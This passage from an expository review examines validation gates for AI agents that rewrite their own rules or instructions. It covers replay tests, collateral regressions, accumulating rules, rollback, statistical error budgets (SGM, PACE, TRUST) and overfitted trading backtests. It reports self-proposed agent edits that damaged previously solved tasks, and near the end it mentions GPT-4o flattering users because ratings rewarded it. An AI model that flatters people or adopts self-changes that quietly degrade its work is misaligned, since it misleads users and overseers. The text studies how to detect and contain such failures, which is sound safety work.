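*Δ*(*i*, *j*) > −0.05 for every replayed case *i* and every metric *j*

Suppose the rule about checking the target path gains 0.30 on its target metric but loses 0.06 on a protected case. The rule easily meets the first condition but fails the second, so the gate rejects it. If the loss were 0.04, the gate would accept it. A gate that only added the two changes would accept the rule in both cases, because the net gains are 0.24 and 0.26.

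Rejecting a change that improves some cases but worsens others is sensible as long as the old behaviour is still right. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested self-changing agents on simulated trading, including markets in which a pattern reversed. After one reversal, an agent proposed instructions that raised its score on the new task by 12.1 and lowered its average on earlier tasks by 2.9. Its gate rejected them because they made too many of the old cases worse. In a separate comparison, adding safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Operators therefore need to review protected cases when conditions change and retire those that no longer represent good behaviour.

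### At most five cases

Each validation round replays at most three failure cases and two protected cases. The failure cases match the problem that prompted the rule, but the Harness does not choose the protected cases for their relevance to that problem.

Suppose the Harness has 40 protected cases on file and a rule would spoil four of them. If the gate picks two at random, the chance that it misses all four is

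(36/40) × (35/39) ≈ 0.81

If the rule would spoil 20 of the 40, the chance of missing them all falls to 24%. So the gate is much better at stopping rules that do widespread damage than rules that spoil one kind of task. Picking protected cases that resemble the rule's subject should help, but Tayebati and colleagues have not tested this.

The saved sessions are also a skewed sample, because the Harness saves a session only when something in it has failed. The protected cases are the metrics on which that same session did well, so a rule that harms only the tasks an agent already does perfectly could pass every replay.

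*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) shows how the choice of test tasks can hide a rule's harm. The tool, also called Cortex, tests a coding agent's rules by running tasks with and without them. Giampieri gave it three deliberately harmful rules, all of which the agent loaded. Cortex first tried each rule on tasks the agent was already failing, where a harmful rule can do little further damage. It reached no verdict on any of the three, even though one broke a task that passed without it. Cortex still kept none of them, because it requires evidence that a rule helps before keeping it.

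### The weaker trial

When the Harness cannot replay a session, or three replay attempts are inconclusive, it uses a *forward trial*. The gate counts how often the original failure recurs over the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure disappears or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. This trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to anything else.

A useless rule can also pass. If a failure occurs in half of all sessions and the new rule makes no difference, the next three sessions will contain at most one failure half the time, and in those cases the gate will keep the rule. If the Harness has no earlier record of the failure, it treats the failure as having occurred in every earlier session. Two failures in three sessions then count as an improvement, so the useless rule passes seven times in eight.

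On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each replay would have required rebuilding the task's environment, so the Harness used only forward trials. The gate kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed there. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the Harness could use replay, but replays often ended too early because the researchers had set the limit in agent turns and the software counted messages.

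The gate kept 1,244 rules across the study, but only 420 had passed a replay. The other 824, about two thirds, had never been tested against a protected case.

### Sixteen paired runs

Tayebati and colleagues used three families of benchmarks:

- AppWorld has 168 tasks that involve simulated apps.
- Terminal-Bench contributed 10 tasks.
- τ²-bench has 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in which the agent serves a simulated customer.

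Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) worked through each of the four task sets with and without the Harness, giving 16 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair received the tasks in the same order and allowed four attempts at each. The benchmarks' own graders determined the results, so an agent could not do well merely by passing the Harness's evaluator.

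The average task score rose in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The first two rows below are those pairs, and the others are the smallest and largest gains:

| Tasks | Model | Without the Harness | With the Harness | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.701 | 0.723 | +0.006 to +0.040 |
| τ²-bench retail | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 0.701 | +0.003 to +0.061 |
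| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.658 | 0.662 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.229 | 0.375 | −0.28 to +0.52 |

If the Harness had no effect, about 0.4 of the 16 intervals would be entirely above zero by chance, so finding two is not strong evidence that it helps. The rise in all 16 pairs is more persuasive. That would be extremely unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent, but they may not be, because the four models did the same tasks in the same order. The Harness as a whole probably helps a little. In the AppWorld run with Terra, it raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 1.8% to 5.4%, or from about three tasks to nine. Neither version solved any task on all four attempts.

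The intervals may also be too narrow. They reflect differences between tasks but not between runs, because the researchers ran each pair only once, and an agent that meets its tasks in another order will write different rules. Lin and colleagues tested one self-changing agent on the same five learning tasks in two orders. In the original order, it ended 5.6 points above an agent that did not change itself, and in reverse order it ended 3.9 points below.

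### Repairs that broke something else

The agents proposed 2,306 rules in the 16 runs, and the gate rejected 1,062 of them. It rejected 383 of these because of their replay results. Of those, 172 had not improved the failure they were meant to fix. The other 211 had fixed their target but harmed a protected case, which Tayebati and colleagues call a collateral regression. In one case the task-completion score fell by 0.60.

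631 rules fixed their target, including the 420 that passed replay. A third of them did measurable damage elsewhere, and a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 631.

The true share could be higher, because the gate looked at no more than two protected cases at a time, or lower, because an agent may do worse on a second attempt by chance. A full replay covers five cases on at least four metrics, which makes at least 20 comparisons. If there were 20, and each score had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 through bad luck, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. The researchers did not repeat the replays to find out how often the verdict would change.

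*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that such damage is common. It compared two gates for agents that edit their own instructions, using five benchmarks and four models. The simpler gate accepted any edit that raised the average score, so an edit could pass by fixing ten problems and breaking nine. The edits it accepted broke up to 45.6% of the problems the agent had already solved. The stricter gate compared the old and new versions problem by problem, limited the share of problems an edit could break and required statistically reliable gains. It reduced the damage in 19 of the 20 settings and eliminated it in 13. Final scores were also 8.7 points higher on average. The same software proposed the edits for both gates, so the improvement came from stricter selection.

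### Rules that pass alone and fail together

In one run, the Harness's advantage disappeared as approved rules accumulated. GPT-5.6 Luna had an average of 13 active rules during the first quarter of the AppWorld tasks and 70 during the last. Its lead over the version without the Harness shrank throughout:

| Quarter of the tasks | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
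| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

The gate had approved each rule individually. A trend this strong would arise by chance in about 2% of single runs, but Tayebati and colleagues examined five runs this way, and the chance of at least one such trend among five is about 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed ahead in every quarter of the same tasks while its rules grew from 10 to 47. The Luna run therefore suggests that accumulated rules can do harm, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

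One possible cause is dilution, in which the relevant rule gets lost among the others. By the last quarter, Luna was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as without the Harness. The other is interference, in which two rules that work well separately conflict. "Always confirm before sending a payment" and "finish the task without asking questions" might each fix a failure, but an agent cannot follow both.

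The data cannot separate the two causes. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to pick the right skill, a short written guide, from a library. It succeeded 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64 and 64% with 256. If rules behave like skills, 70 of them should cause only mild dilution. The Harness may be more vulnerable, however, because a candidate rule can get more attention during its test than after approval. During the test, it always appears in full when the agent opens its file. Once approved, it may have to compete for one of eight places when the agent searches that file.

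The Harness does test the whole rule set. A separate guard replays all the saved cases with all the active rules and raises an alarm if any case's score falls by 0.05 or more on any metric. But the guard can miss a small decline spread across many tasks. If 40 tasks each lose 0.016, the average falls by 0.016 and no single task comes near the 0.05 limit. The guard also replays only saved failures, whereas Luna's decline was measured over all the tasks. And if dilution was the cause, a replay might not recreate the crowded files the agent had to search during live work.

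The researchers detected the decline only because they had also run every task without the Harness. A company could also run a small random share of its tasks without it, just as YouTube could keep some users on an old ranking model.

Other designs check new rules against the ones already in place. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that tests each of an agent's skills alone, then adds it only if it improves results when combined with those already chosen. Without the joint test, the number of skills grew from 37 to 58 and the agent's success rate fell from 72% to 64%. The system in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), which writes scripts for chip-design software, tests its accumulated notes on reserved tasks after each round. It accepted two rounds of notes and rolled back the third, which also did worse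 on a separate set of test tasks.

Deleting old rules can help too. Cortex removes one rule at a time, measures how the agent performs without it, and deletes the rule if the agent doesn't need it. In Giampieri's tests, this procedure gave the expected verdict on six of eight items.

### Spending and waiting

The agents' work cost $177.06 without the Harness and $211.46 with it. Writing and testing repairs cost another $92.90, which brought the total to 1.72 times the cost without the Harness. Averaged over roughly 5,400 attempts, the total rose from 3.3 cents to 5.6 cents per attempt.

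The delay is a bigger obstacle. Tayebati and colleagues report running times of about 1.7 to 7 times the original, although their figures for individual runs range from 2 to almost 9 times. An AppWorld attempt with Terra took 109 seconds instead of 17, or about 8 extra seconds per turn. A customer waiting in a chat would notice the delay, but someone who leaves an agent to work overnight might not care.

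Most of the delay comes from scoring each turn before the next one begins (*synchronous* checking). The gate runs in the background. An operator could move the scoring there too, but a warning might then arrive too late to help with the current task. The researchers did not test that version.

### The missing comparison

Tayebati and colleagues compared the Harness with an agent that had no notices and no rules. They did not test the Harness with its gate switched off, so that the agent would receive the same kinds of notice and write rules in the same way, but each rule would become permanent at once. The higher scores could therefore come from the feedback, or from the extra work it prompted, rather than from the gate. Agents with the Harness took up to 1.8 more turns per attempt.

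The 211 collateral regressions support the claim that agents often propose repairs that do damage elsewhere, at least by the Harness's own measurements. The study does not establish that the gate improved the final scores or was worth using. Some of the rejected rules might have been harmless in live use, and the guard might have caught others later. Adding the rejected rules back in would not show how the agent would have scored without the gate, because an agent that had kept a bad rule would have met different failures and written different rules afterwards.

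Shang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison with their own system. Over five rounds, an agent wrote skills based on 50 command-line tasks and attempted the same tasks again:

| Round | Every skill admitted | Skills admitted through the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 52% | 68% |
| 5 | 50% | 72% |

By the end, the agent without a gate had 179 skills and the one with a gate had 37. The 22-point gap is large, but the agents were tested on the same tasks they had learned from. On 200 shorter tasks from another benchmark, the success rate was 69% with the gated skills and 65.5% with the ungated ones, a difference of only seven tasks. The researchers suggest that bad skills do the most harm in long, multi-step tasks. That is plausible, and it would make a gate most valuable for the long tasks that companies increasingly give to agents.

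### Undoing edits instead of blocking them

*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) puts an assistant's edits into effect before judging them, and relies on version control and rollback. An edit stays if users' average rating, on a scale of one to five stars, rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. If the edit fails this test, the assistant may repair it once. After a second failure, the system restores the last good version. An administrator can also veto an edit.

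This approach is simpler and needs no saved cases, but a higher average rating can hide serious harm to a few users, just as the spam filter's higher overall accuracy hid its errors in Portuguese. A protected case from the harmed group could reveal that harm.

The evidence for the design comes from one support engineer at Adobe. He used it for about 300 sessions, during which the assistant's instructions changed 80 times. He resolved far more tickets than he had without AI, but that comparison is weak evidence for the rollback system. Early on, he reversed about a quarter of the proposed changes himself, so the ratings were not the only check.

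How well a rollback works also depends on what the operator restores. When Shang and colleagues deleted eight harmful skills from their ungated agent, it regained only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since its peak. The agent had been able to see the harmful skills when it wrote later ones, and some of the later ones repeated their mistakes. Deleting those as well brought the recovery to 6.7 points.

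Removing skills one by one can't undo the damage, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible. But restoring the complete set of skills from round 3 should bring back that round's performance, because the model's weights had not changed. This would discard the 74 skills added since then, including any good ones. A system can do this if it saves complete versions and someone can tell which was the last good one. Identifying that version would have been difficult in the Luna run, where the advantage faded gradually.

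## How much evidence a gate needs: the Statistical Gödel Machine and overfitted backtests

Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes to its own instructions, none of which makes any difference, and a gate tests each one at a 5% false-positive rate. About ten will pass by luck (200 × 0.05).

A stricter test only postpones the problem. If a useless change passes with probability *p*, on average one in every 1/*p* such changes passes. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that proposes 100 useless changes a week will accept one about every two years.

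Even if 10 of the original 200 changes were real improvements and the gate accepted 8 of them, at a 5% error rate it would also accept about 9.5 of the 190 useless ones.

Many self-changing agents use a much looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own instructions, using the same 40 mathematics problems to judge every edit. The models' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available. The rule accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

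PACE, the replacement that ZayxShawn proposes, works like a series of bets. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. If the stake reaches 20, the gate accepts the change. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but a new version that loses once needs ten.

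For a useless change, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore check the stake after every problem and stop early, a procedure that would invalidate an ordinary 5% test. Statisticians call the stake an *e-value*. In the same experiment, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. But its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could still produce ten mistakes.

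### How many tasks one test needs

The number of tasks depends mainly on how small a gain the gate has to recognise. Suppose the gate runs both versions on *n* randomly chosen tasks and subtracts the old score from the new score on each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average difference can stray above the true average gain:

P(observed average − true average ≥ *ε*) ≤ e^(−2*nε*²/*R*²)

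Here *ε* is the margin of error, and *R* is the range of the differences, from the smallest possible to the largest. To keep this probability at or below an error rate *δ*, the right-hand side must be no larger than *δ*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ *R*² ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

If scores run from 0 to 1, the differences run from −1 to 1 and *R* is 2. For a margin of 0.05 and an error rate of 1%,

*n* ≥ 4 × 4.605 / (2 × 0.0025) ≈ 3,700

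With that many tasks, a gate that accepts only observed gains of at least 0.05 passes a useless change at most 1% of the time. But it also rejects a change with a true gain of exactly 0.05 about half the time. The gate could accept most such changes by lowering its threshold to 0.025, but it would then need about 14,700 tasks to keep the 1% limit.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed, whereas cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. A gate can therefore guard strictly against lucky results with relatively few extra tasks, but it needs many more to detect small gains.

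Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 220 tasks instead of 3,700. That is still far more than the five cases in a full replay by the Self-Healing Harness. If each case were a coin toss, a useless change would win all five about 3% of the time.

### Spreading an error budget over an endless series

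An *error budget* limits the chance that a gate accepts even one useless change over the system's whole life. The gate assigns part of the budget to each test. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent, so the parts only need to add up to the total, *δ*. In an endless series they have to shrink, for example as

*δ*(*t*) = 6*δ*/(π²*t*²)

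where *t* is the number of the test. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the parts add up to exactly *δ*. With a total budget of 5% and a margin of 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives these requirements:

| Test | Permitted error rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 2,800 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 6,500 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 10,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 13,800 |

The thousandth test has a permitted error rate a million times lower than the first but needs only about five times as many tasks.

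### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine changed itself only after proving that the change was useful. The Statistical Gödel Machine (*SGM*; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. It is only a gate, so any program can propose the changes. In the main experiments, the proposed changes were new training settings for image classifiers.

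The gate trains the old and new versions with the same random seeds and compares their results seed by seed. It accepts a change if the lower confidence bound on the average gain is above zero, or if an e-value is high enough. Because training takes a lot of compute, each candidate first goes through *screening*, with few seeds and short training. Promising candidates then go through *confirmation*, with more seeds and longer training.

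The clearest refusal came on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. A change in how the training images were blended looked 2.9 points better in screening with four seeds. In confirmation, with 12 seeds and more than twice as much training, the new version got 72.6% right and the old one 76.7%. Luck may not fully explain the reversal, since a setting can help in short training and hurt in long training.

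On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, the gate rejected nine of ten proposals, including five that appeared to improve accuracy by up to 0.25 points. It accepted one that appeared to raise accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56%. That gain is doubtful, because the accuracy listed for the version in use in later rounds is 57.45%. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues put the gain at 1.54 points.

In the revision they also stopped counting two of the 2025 acceptances, because the lower bounds in their own graphs were below zero. One of these changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs, from 85.5% to 87.9%. That gain was probably real, as it was more than ten times its standard error. But if the difference in accuracy can be anything from −100 to 100 points, Hoeffding's margin for 25 pairs is over 40 points, even with an allowed error rate of 10%.

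The revision adds simulations in which the true effect of every change is known. In one, a program adjusted the precision of a numerical calculation. When it adopted every change that passed screening, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy requirement included a harmful change. With confirmation, none did. Another simulation compared SGM's budget with a fixed 5% error rate per test, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds:

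| Size of the larger gains | Rule | Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change | Good changes accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 |
| 0.25 | Budget | 0.15% | 5.03 |
| 0.10 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 |
| 0.10 | Budget | 0.15% | 0.32 |

Even the fixed rule made few mistakes, because screening removed many useless changes and the betting test erred less often than its 5% limit allowed. The budget caused SGM to lose few good changes when gains were large, but three quarters of them when gains were small. A better test could have recovered some of these. At the first confirmation, SGM detected a gain of 0.10 in 23.6% of cases, while the best possible test with the same error rate and at most 512 observations would have detected it in 62.0%. By the tenth confirmation, the figures were 4.6% and 14.6%, so even the best test would have missed most small gains.

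Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test in such a simulation is capped at the same number of observations, a gate with a shrinking budget will accept only a finite number of changes. Scrivens's theorem leads to a similar standstill. A gate can avoid it by using more observations in later tests, because more data separates useful changes from useless ones more clearly.

### Better on average, and no worse on old tasks

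Wei and colleagues distinguish *admission*, which requires strong evidence that a change improves the average result, from *retention*, which means keeping the system's earlier abilities. For admission, they assume up to *K* candidates in each of *T* rounds and *m* fresh tasks per round that had no influence on the candidates. The gate subtracts a margin from each observed gain,

√(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*)/*m*)

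and accepts a candidate only if the remainder is above zero. The chance of any wrong acceptance is then at most *δ*. With five candidates in each of 40 rounds, a 5% budget and a margin of 0.05, the gate needs about 6,600 fresh tasks per round, or 265,000 in all.

A change can pass this test and still make the system worse at one kind of task. To preserve existing abilities, designers have to limit how much performance can drop on each earlier group of tasks. Even so, the permitted drops add up over many updates, as the weekly changes to the recalibrated trading model do.

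### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Trading firms face the same problem when they choose a strategy by *backtest*, a simulation on past prices. They often score each strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, its average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. For a worthless strategy, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, an annual ratio estimated from *y* years of data has a standard error of about 1/√*y*.

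Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of *N* independent worthless strategies will look. Measured in standard errors, its expected score is about

(1 − *γ*) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

where *γ* ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, e ≈ 2.718, and *Z*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve. For 1,000 strategies this gives

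0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 ≈ 3.26

With five years of data, that is a Sharpe ratio of 3.26/√5 ≈ 1.46. A single worthless strategy, chosen in advance, would reach that ratio less than once in 1,700 attempts. Over the same period, only about 45 attempts are enough to expect a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of attempts and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Their measure is

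DSR = *Z*[(*S* − *S*₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *aS* + (*k* − 1)*S*²/4)]

Here *S* is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per day and *T* is the number of days. The skewness *a* is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *k* is higher if extreme days are common. *Z* converts the result into a probability. The threshold *S*₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of *N* worthless strategies. It equals the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts.

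Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual ratio of 1.6 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns are normally distributed. With no correction for the search (*S*₀ = 0), the formula gives 99.98%. If the ratios vary across the strategies only as much as chance predicts, the threshold *S*₀ rises to 1.46 a year and the result falls to 63%.

The probability that the true ratio is positive depends partly on how many of the 1,000 strategies were good, so the page *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) oversimplifies when it describes this figure as that probability. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists a similar confusion among five common errors.

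The correction also needs an accurate count of attempts. If the researcher reports only 10 of the 1,000 attempts, the result rises from 63% to 98%. Bailey and colleagues note that analysts rarely report the number. An automated system can log every candidate, and the log will stay complete as long as the system cannot delete entries. The logged total may overstate the number of independent attempts, since many candidates will be slight variations on one another.

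### When a test set wears out

A firm might reserve two years of prices and test only its best strategy on them. The first test is sound. But if the strategy fails and the firm tries another, the reserved prices become part of the search. The firm learns something about them from each result, and builds its next candidates on versions that did well on them by chance. Wei and colleagues warn that correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this, because the usual correction assumes that the test data did not influence the candidates.

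Fresh data for every test solves the problem but is expensive. A gate can reuse one large set more safely if it reveals only whether each candidate passed. Forty answers of pass or fail can form at most 2⁴⁰ sequences, which limits how many different comparisons the system could ever reach. If the error budget covers all of them, it also covers the 40 that actually take place. With a 5% budget and a margin of 0.05, the set needs

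800 × ln(2⁴⁰/0.05) ≈ 24,600 tasks

Forty fresh sets would need about 5,300 tasks each, or 214,000 in total. The calculation fails if the system can see the scores or the tasks, because it could then reach far more candidates.

Wu and colleagues draw new random cases from a fixed pool for each test, so their guarantee covers performance on the pool but not on cases outside it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate, TRUST, that also draws from a fixed pool but requires stronger results when it is likely to reuse a task. In one experiment, 23% of the changes TRUST accepted without this correction brought no improvement. The strongest correction reduced that share to zero. A moderate correction gave the highest final score, but the researchers have no method for calculating the right strength from data.

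In finance, a firm can also wait for new prices, which the strategy cannot have been fitted to. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. But after six months the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so even a good strategy could easily look worthless.

### Objections to statistical gates

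Strict gates reject good changes, and Gao and colleagues show how costly this can be. They compared five gates on three benchmarks with two language models, running each combination five times for 30 rounds. The averages below are across the six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Share of accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
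| SGM with Hoeffding's bound | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM with a bound based on observed variation | 0 | No changes accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two SGM gates accepted a total of three changes in 60 runs. With only 200 examples in the validation sets, the Hoeffding margin is 0.21 even at a 1% error rate, so most real gains were too small to pass.

TRUST accepts more changes because it limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any bad change. Each acceptance lets it be less strict in the next test. But its formal guarantee in these experiments was weak, because it allowed an average of up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the true score by 10 points or more and did not count smaller losses. The observed results were much better than the guarantee required.

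The loosest gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, although nearly half the changes it accepted did not help. For a research agent in a sandbox, whose operator can restore any earlier version, a strict lifetime budget may therefore do more harm than good. It makes more sense for an agent that handles payments, because one bad change could do damage that a rollback cannot undo.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate can also prevent an agent from improving beyond a certain level. The paper's gate limits how much performance can change on tasks the agent already does well, and assumes that performance could fall by the full limit. Suppose the limit is 5 points and measurement errors total 3 points. An agent that succeeds on 93% of tasks can gain at most 7 points, but the gate has to allow for 0.93 × 5 + 3 = 7.65 points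 of losses and errors, so it would reject even a perfect repair. The paper proposes measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the maximum.

Changing conditions create a different problem, because a test result applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose a new version has a measured gain of 5 points, and then 3% of the tasks are replaced. In the worst case, the new version had won on all the tasks that were removed and loses on all their replacements, which turns the gain into a loss of 1 point. Cai and colleagues handle this by subtracting an allowance for drift from the guaranteed gain. The operator also has to repeat the test on recent data. This is harder for traders, because using only the latest year of a five-year backtest more than doubles the standard error.

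More data also cannot reveal a harm that the score does not measure. A million thumbs-up ratings would only have shown more precisely that users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Wei and colleagues' admission rule allows for a gap between the score and the real goal. If the two can differ by up to 3 points for each version, a candidate needs 6 more points of measured gain to pass. Estimating that gap takes independent evidence, such as human assessment.

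The gate needs a separate test for a known harm, and that test must be large if the harm is rare. Testers need to run about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. No number of tasks is enough for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the operator still needs staged release, monitoring and a way to stop the system.
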